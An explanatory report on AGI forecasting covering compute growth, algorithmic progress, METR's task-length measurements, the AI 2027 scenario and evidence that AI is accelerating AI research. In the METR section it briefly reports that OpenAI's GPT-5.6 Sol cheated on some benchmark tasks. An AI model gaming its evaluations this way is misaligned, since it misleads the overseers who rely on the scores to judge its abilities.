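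Yudkowsky's second factor, the rate at which researchers learn to build AI, is harder to answer. It is roughly what Cotra called algorithmic progress, which was her model's least accurate input. Yudkowsky had expected the trouble to come instead from a new approach that no efficiency trend could capture, much as engineers could not build an aeroplane at any price in 1900 but could by 1920. Alexander thinks that no such shift has occurred. He considers the nearest candidate, the training of models to reason at length before answering, which began in about 2024, too small to explain the error in Cotra's model. He thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before the 2050s, because existing methods might succeed early or researchers might replace them, and so far the first seems to be happening.

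## Measured growth in computing power and what it says about future models

Researchers now measure most of the growth rates that Cotra had to guess. The non-profit Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,200 AI systems and estimates how much training compute many of them used. Forecasters can use these estimates to work out how fast AI's main input is growing and roughly how long that growth can last. They can't use them to work out how much compute AGI needs, which is still as uncertain as it was in the biological anchors model.

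### Estimating the compute behind a model

Developers rarely publish training compute, so researchers estimate it from other details. Training a language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token of text (a word or part of one). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If a company describes its hardware instead, researchers can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and the share of the chips' capacity that the run used.

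Many companies now don't disclose the details needed to calculate a model's training compute. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores, arriving at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and labelled the figure "low-precision". An estimate like this can't be evidence that more compute leads to better scores, because it is based on that assumption.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The 90% confidence interval is four to six times a year, which compounds over four years to between 256 and about 1,300 times. The largest training run in the institute's summary is xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,700 times as much as GPT-3.

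Older studies found different rates. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold a year. A 2022 paper by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated growth for notable models at about fourfold a year since 2010. In 2024, Epoch AI found that growth at the frontier had slowed to 4.2 times a year around 2018. One possible reason is that developers had been using far less hardware than they could have bought, so they could scale up very quickly until they caught up. Extending OpenAI's trend for five years from 2018 would have overestimated compute more than a hundredfold, so extrapolating trends in AI can also produce forecasts that are far too early.

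The same 2024 analysis allows a fairer test. Using only models released before mid-2020, a forecaster would have found that training compute was growing by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 for the largest ones. Extending those rates from GPT-3 gives between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. This falls within the predicted range, though the range is wide enough to cover more than a year of growth.

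### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Developers increase training compute by using more chips, buying faster ones and running them for longer. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these factors, using data on frontier models since 2018.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 27% |
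| **All three multiplied** | **3.65** | |

A trend fitted directly to training compute for these models shows growth by a factor of 4.17 a year. The two figures differ mainly because the database lacks some of the details for many models. Among models with all three details recorded, the product grows by a factor of 4.27 a year, close to the direct trend. Both are below the fivefold figure, which covers only language models and starts in 2020.

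Longer training runs will probably be the first factor to stop adding to growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year and will reach about nine months around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). Beyond that length, a developer does better to wait and start a shorter run with newer chips and methods. If runs stop lengthening, growth in training compute would fall from five times a year to about 3.6 times, unless developers add chips faster.

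Most of the growth has come from spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, for combined growth of about 5.2-fold a year. Cotra had expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. Since 2023 it has halved every 1.7 years on average. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

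### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because nobody can count it directly. Researchers instead estimate how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes two ways to do this. One is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at different dates, and draw a line through them. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and release date, and credit better methods with any improvement that compute doesn't explain.

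Both approaches have too little data. Published estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and lines fitted to a handful of models have given absurd figures, as high as 30,000. The more credible central estimates are much closer together. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 times a year, based on the falling price of running openly available models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about 6. Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says his guess might change from day to day.

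At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Developers who are catching up can train on the output of the model they want to match, which is called distillation. In one early case, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of the compute. A company building the most capable model has no better model to copy, so catch-up rates probably overstate progress towards AGI.

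One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, the stage when developers teach a model to reason, where the leading companies have recently put much of their effort.

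### Gains that depend on scale

A better method also may not save everyone the same proportion of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed modern components one at a time and measured how much extra compute each model then needed. Most components cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the individual savings would give 21.7.

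They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If the gap keeps widening at this rate, it reaches a factor of 352 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend level for notable models in 2023 (GPT-4 used over a thousand times more). Better guidance on dividing compute between a larger model and more data multiplies the gain by 3.7, a factor that also depends on scale, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. The total gain is a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

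Suppose a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 for small models and by a factor of 100 for models trained with a thousand times more compute. A developer who adopts it and then increases compute fivefold a year will appear to improve its algorithms 1.7-fold a year for more than four years, without inventing anything further. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that developers who had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained only a factor of 20 from better algorithms over the period, less than from better hardware.

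These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a hundred thousand times less than the 2023 models to which Gundlach and colleagues apply the trend. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data, which may matter more than design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the training recipes and text collections of 2019 with those of recent years and found that better data had contributed more, although they call it naive to conclude that work on the models was unimportant. Ho thinks that both data and scale play a large part. He points out that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

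### Effective compute

Multiplying the two growth rates gives the growth of effective compute, the quantity that Cotra's model compares with the training requirement. The table uses fivefold growth in training compute throughout.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 10.5 times | 2.9 years |
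| 3 times | 15 times | 2.6 years |
| 6 times | 30 times | 2.0 years |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 50 times | 1.8 years |

Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6 times a year, at which a thousandfold increase would take 5.4 years. Even the slowest row in the table is nearly twice as fast, and a fivefold disagreement about algorithms changes the time to a thousandfold increase by only about a year. However, the table treats growth in training compute and algorithmic progress as independent. If much of algorithmic progress depends on scale, slower growth in training compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

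### From compute to capability

Scaling laws describe how a language model's errors in predicting text fall as its developer increases model size, data and compute. They have held over a very wide range of compute, but they don't predict when a model will acquire a particular skill.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to track models' skills over time. Any one benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index uses a technique from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. If some models were tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, so the index can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

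As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a model of capability *C* should achieve the following score on a benchmark of difficulty *D*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

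Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that a trend line fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026 reaches about 166 in mid-September, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166. This result supports the trend, but it covers only one model and three months.

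The faster rate may not apply to all skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress, including the index, and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three. Those three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The fourth measure, built from WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for. However, the measure also has little data from before 2024.

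No score on the index corresponds to AGI. Epoch AI says the scale is arbitrary and has no maximum, and that equal steps on it need not mean equal steps in anything else people care about. One score cannot represent human ability, because an ordinary person does well on simple visual puzzles but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models have shown the opposite pattern. The overall score also hides differences between models. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index in September, but Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of it on software engineering.

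The index does not reflect skills that none of its benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and reported that they struggle to learn from experience. Most jobs require this skill, so if it improves slowly, AGI could be late even while the index keeps rising by 14 points a year.

### How long the growth can last

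*Trends in AI* says that the growth in compute, costs and power appears set to continue through 2030, but some of the institute's other figures suggest that sustaining it will be difficult.

Electricity may be the easier problem. The largest data centres now draw about one gigawatt, roughly as much as a million American homes. Epoch AI projected in a 2025 study, summarised by Human Progress, that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need nine gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Builders can finish a gigawatt site in about two years, so they still have time to start sites that would open by 2030.

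The sites already planned are growing more slowly than training compute. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which implies growth of about 2.2 times a year. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. Using that whole site to train one model for nine months would provide about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by autumn 2028. Growth of five times a year from Grok 4 would require about twice that. Companies could close the gap by connecting several sites or using less precise arithmetic, but they will have few such options left once a single run uses all of the world's largest data centre.

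Chip supply is a tighter limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If one developer's needs grow fivefold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, its share must double every year. A developer with 10% would need 80% after three years. Epoch AI finds that the leading laboratories still use less than half of the world's AI compute, so for now their use can grow faster than the total supply, but within a few years their growth may depend on how fast factories expand. In 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, rather than the processors.

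Faster expansion would be very expensive. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so even 2.5-fold annual growth in the supply of computing power requires spending to grow about 1.7-fold a year. By 2030, spending would reach about $8 trillion a year, or roughly a quarter of today's American economy.

AI companies' income is rising fast enough to pay for some of this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If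 either company's revenue kept growing at these rates, it would become a sizeable part of the whole economy within a few years.

Developers may also run short of data. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post introducing an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, predicts that they will run out between 2028 and 2031, about when they need new chip factories. It concludes that progress will then be slower than people expect, unless AGI has already arrived.

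### If AGI has not arrived before a slowdown

A slowdown around 2030 would affect some AGI forecasts more than others. The table below is an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes that effective compute grows 15-fold a year from the start of 2027. In the last column, growth slows to threefold a year from the start of 2031.

| Further effective compute AGI needs | AGI without a slowdown | AGI with a slowdown |
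|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ times | Mid-2030 | Mid-2030 |
| 10⁶ times | Early 2032 | Late 2033 |
| 10⁸ times | Late 2033 | Late 2037 |
| 10¹⁰ times | Mid-2035 | Early 2042 |

As in Cotra's model, an error in the requirement matters more once growth slows. Here, a requirement 100 times larger delays AGI by 1.7 years before the slowdown and by more than four years afterwards. Someone who expects a slowdown should therefore give AGI a higher chance in each of the next few years than in each year after 2030, and leave a long tail of late dates. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on compute now put AGI in the 2030s, so many of these forecasts depend on how fast computing power grows in that period.

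The usual reply is that other inputs can substitute for computing power, as they recently did. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, yet GPT-5 scored 150 on the index against 138. GPT-5 had a smaller base model and much more reasoning training. Developers can also use their existing chips more efficiently. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. AI may also increasingly do the research that produces better methods. Data shortages would slow that process but probably not stop it from accelerating, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).

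GPT-5 is weaker evidence than it seems because reasoning training was new and had used little compute until then. OpenAI could multiply that compute many times at modest cost, but it can't do so indefinitely. Researchers also need compute to find better methods. If the most valuable improvements look unimpressive in small models, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, researchers with limited compute may not notice them. The other inputs could keep AI improving after 2030, but none has a measured trend comparable to the one for training compute on which to base a forecast.

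## Extrapolating task length and research speed: METR's measurements and the AI Futures forecasts

Forecasters can't tell from growth in computing power what work the next model will be able to do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures models' abilities more directly by giving models and people the same tasks. The AI Futures Project has relied heavily on METR's results, first on the length of the tasks AI can complete and more recently on how much AI speeds up AI research.

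### Timing people, then models

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. The current test has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the professionals who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and staff check whether it cheated.

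METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes people and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, such a curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task, because 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so its 80% horizon is 3 hours. If β is 0.7, the 80% horizon is only 1.7 hours.

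A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon can have a far from even chance on a particular two-hour task. When GPT-5's horizon stood at 2 hours 17 minutes, it always completed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The comparison overstates AI's abilities in some ways. METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, as a new contractor would, so someone who already knew it would probably finish sooner. Unlike most work, the tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and METR found that models did worse on messier tasks.

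### Doubling times

METR originally found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and re-estimated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made recent progress look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

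A forecaster who extends the trend has to choose among these rates. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates, so the forecaster can use the same doubling times for both. In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 645 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 9.3 times to reach it.

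| Doubling time | AI completes a year's work with 80% success |
|---|---|
| 196 days | May 2031 |
| 131 days | September 2029 |
| 89 days | August 2028 |

### A test with too few hard tasks

The extrapolation extends far beyond the task lengths METR has tested. In March, METR (2026) reported that none of its tasks took people more than 30 hours. In the January version, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

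A test can measure a model's limit only if the model fails enough of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded on some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Understanding AI, David Rein of METR insisted that warnings about the noise in this estimate should be taken literally.

The choice of curve adds uncertainty. A logistic curve is very sensitive to the few easy tasks that a strong model fails. METR found that other reasonable curves could lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and double the 80% horizon.

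In May METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later it could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excludes those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. At 89 days per doubling, the difference between the lowest and highest figures is more than a year of progress.

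METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that depend on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both skills matter for research because researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking.

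### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model and now works at METR, forecast on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she chose a higher figure in case progress had sped up, as she recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40.

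Opus 4.6 came out about three weeks later, and its estimated time horizon of 12 hours made her think she had been much too conservative. That estimate is weak evidence by itself, because the lower end of its interval is barely above the record she had started from. She relied more on the results for individual tasks. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of the test's 19 software tasks of over eight hours at least some of the time, and four reliably. By March she expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

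The faster trend was already visible in January. On METR's old tasks, the horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024. Extending that rate from November 2025 gives a horizon of about 60 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra had allowed for a speed-up, but her 80th percentile was well below that figure.

Cotra also doubts that very long horizons mean much. Unlike a one-hour bug fix, a year-long project usually consists of many shorter pieces that can be divided among several people. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might plan the work and assign it to others, and together they could keep a project of any size moving. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. To the extent it does work, the 2,000-hour target in the extrapolation above is too demanding.

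### Grading *AI 2027*

In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the scenario's many numerical predictions to estimate that progress had run at 65% (February 2026) or 75% (July 2026) of its pace. If progress continued at 65%, the events it sets in 2027 would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

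The results varied widely by measure. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation was also lower than predicted, while its annualized revenue was slightly higher, at about $20 billion compared with a predicted $18 billion. AI was speeding up research less than predicted, mainly because the scenario's authors had overestimated how much it was already helping when they wrote it.

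The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction, because the published graph contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as on the published curve, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model the graph was meant to show.

### Two milestones and a model

The AI Futures Project now forecasts several steps toward AGI. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A more capable AI, the superhuman AI researcher, is so good at research that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group's version of AGI, which it calls top-expert-dominating AI, is at least as good as leading experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

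| Median date for the automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both had moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025, and these revisions moved them earlier. All of the forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can.

The group's model tracks effective compute, which combines training compute with better methods. To find how much an automated coder needs, the group chooses the time horizon it would have, then extends the relationship between past models' horizons and their effective compute to that point. The simulation then calculates when a company will have that much effective compute, taking into account the help AI gives to the company's own research.

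In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) adopted METR's new tasks and added new models. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Opus 4.6 impressed him, he cut the 80% horizon required of an automated coder from three years of work to one. In the simple extrapolation from 3.1 hours, the lower requirement brings the automated coder forward by only about six months, compared with 14 for the shorter doubling time.

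Even with both changes, steady doubling every four months wouldn't reach a year of work until June 2029, a year after Kokotajlo's new median. The model also allows the trend to accelerate. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, AI would reach a year of work by June 2028. Its horizon would be infinite by September 2029, because infinitely many such doublings would take only 40 months in total. METR's data up to March 2025 fitted steady doubling much better than this kind of acceleration, but an acceleration that had only just begun would have been hard to detect.

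### Why the forecasters turned to coding speed

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how much the trend will accelerate, and small differences in the assumed acceleration can move the forecast date by years. In August, Lifland and his co-authors therefore added a second basis for their forecast, how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

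A speed-up of 1 means AI gives no help, so the method extrapolates the gain, which is the speed-up minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

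The end point is easier to define than a time horizon, but the starting point is hard to measure. In a METR study from early 2026, AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic staff reported an average fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI helped as much as having every employee work four times as fast. METR (2026) also criticised the sample size and framing of Anthropic's staff survey when it reviewed one of the company's risk reports in May.

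If the true speed-up in August was 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029 instead of May 2028. Correcting a fivefold overestimate of the gain therefore moves the date back by a year, while doubling the doubling time would move it back by almost two. The doubling time also comes mainly from surveys, although a constant tendency to exaggerate would distort it less than it distorts the size of the speed-up.

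A third method uses company revenue, and all three gave similar dates. The authors find this agreement somewhat encouraging, but it is less so because the same few people chose the inputs for each method.

Anthropic engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment that doesn't rely on self-reports. METR randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large gain between two models, but the experiment was a pilot with a single, easily scored task.

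### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate had been about 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

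The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

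METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

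In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). By November it was telling investors that it might "imminently" reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of research speed caused by AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double.

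1. Overall progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and training runs grow no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Better methods come from both labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power. If the two matter equally, a speed-up in labour counts only as its square root. Labour must then be four to nine times as productive.
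3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further gain takes more work. Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain. The match is less reassuring because Kokotajlo, one of the most bullish forecasters, estimated in August that AI sped up coding only twofold. Either the speed-up from AI grew enormously in a few months, he badly underestimated it, or something other than AI explains much of the faster progress.

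### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues responded within a week. They attributed about 80% of METR's doubling to AI, which implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74). By that estimate, the real world was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Nine months earlier, the same group had judged it to be well behind. Even in Kokotajlo's August model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance.

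They then estimated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration | July to September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

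The forecasters all now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The change is most striking for Lifland, who in August gave an automated coder only a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and thought it might take until 2070 or later.

The February date deserves the least weight. It treats the 1.7-fold speed-up as known, although METR's estimate has a wide range, and it discards more than 96% of Kokotajlo's simulated futures. Someone who thought a 1.7-fold speed-up very unlikely and then saw an imprecise measurement of it should normally settle on a lower figure, unless the surprise made them stop trusting the old model. The authors suspected that the model was wrong but had not worked out how. The slower methods in the table depend less on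 it, and they still give dates well before Lifland's August median.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also expected a smaller speed-up, predicting 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's assessment, so part of the news was already available.

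Tom Davidson draws a more limited conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now expects companies to automate AI research sooner, because AI is both better at it and improving faster than he had realised. He is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of progress from extra labour rules out the view that computing power already limits research severely, but computing power could still become the limit later.

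### Other explanations, and other companies

The blogger Nostalgebraist offers a rival account in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the capabilities index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did the same only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's speedup may reflect the same gain from reasoning training, a year later.

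METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the fast progress in late 2025. It claims that AI is the main reason progress is still fast, but it could not publish its grounds for that. If the gain came from a new kind of training, Anthropic should improve at a higher but steady rate in 2027, whereas if ever better AI is speeding up research, its progress should keep getting faster.

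The published scores don't yet show whether the pace of progress increased or there was just a single jump. Mowshowitz says there is a case, looking only at public models, for a single jump with the release of Mythos and no other change in pace. Anthropic's internal models are evidence against that. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump combined with a 1.63-fold increase in pace fits quite well. That increase would still be an acceleration, but smaller than METR's central estimate.

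Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own research in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and one model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

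On 29 November, however, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements can both be true, because if ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra assumes, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer models, since the company released four in seven weeks that autumn. But his interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, and the company has reason to praise its own products.

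Google's experience suggests that Anthropic's pace may not be typical of the industry. This matters less for an AGI forecast, because AGI arrives as soon as any one company builds it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam criticizes the task-length forecasts by comparing them with OpenAI's and Google's data on the work their staff give to AI. At 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

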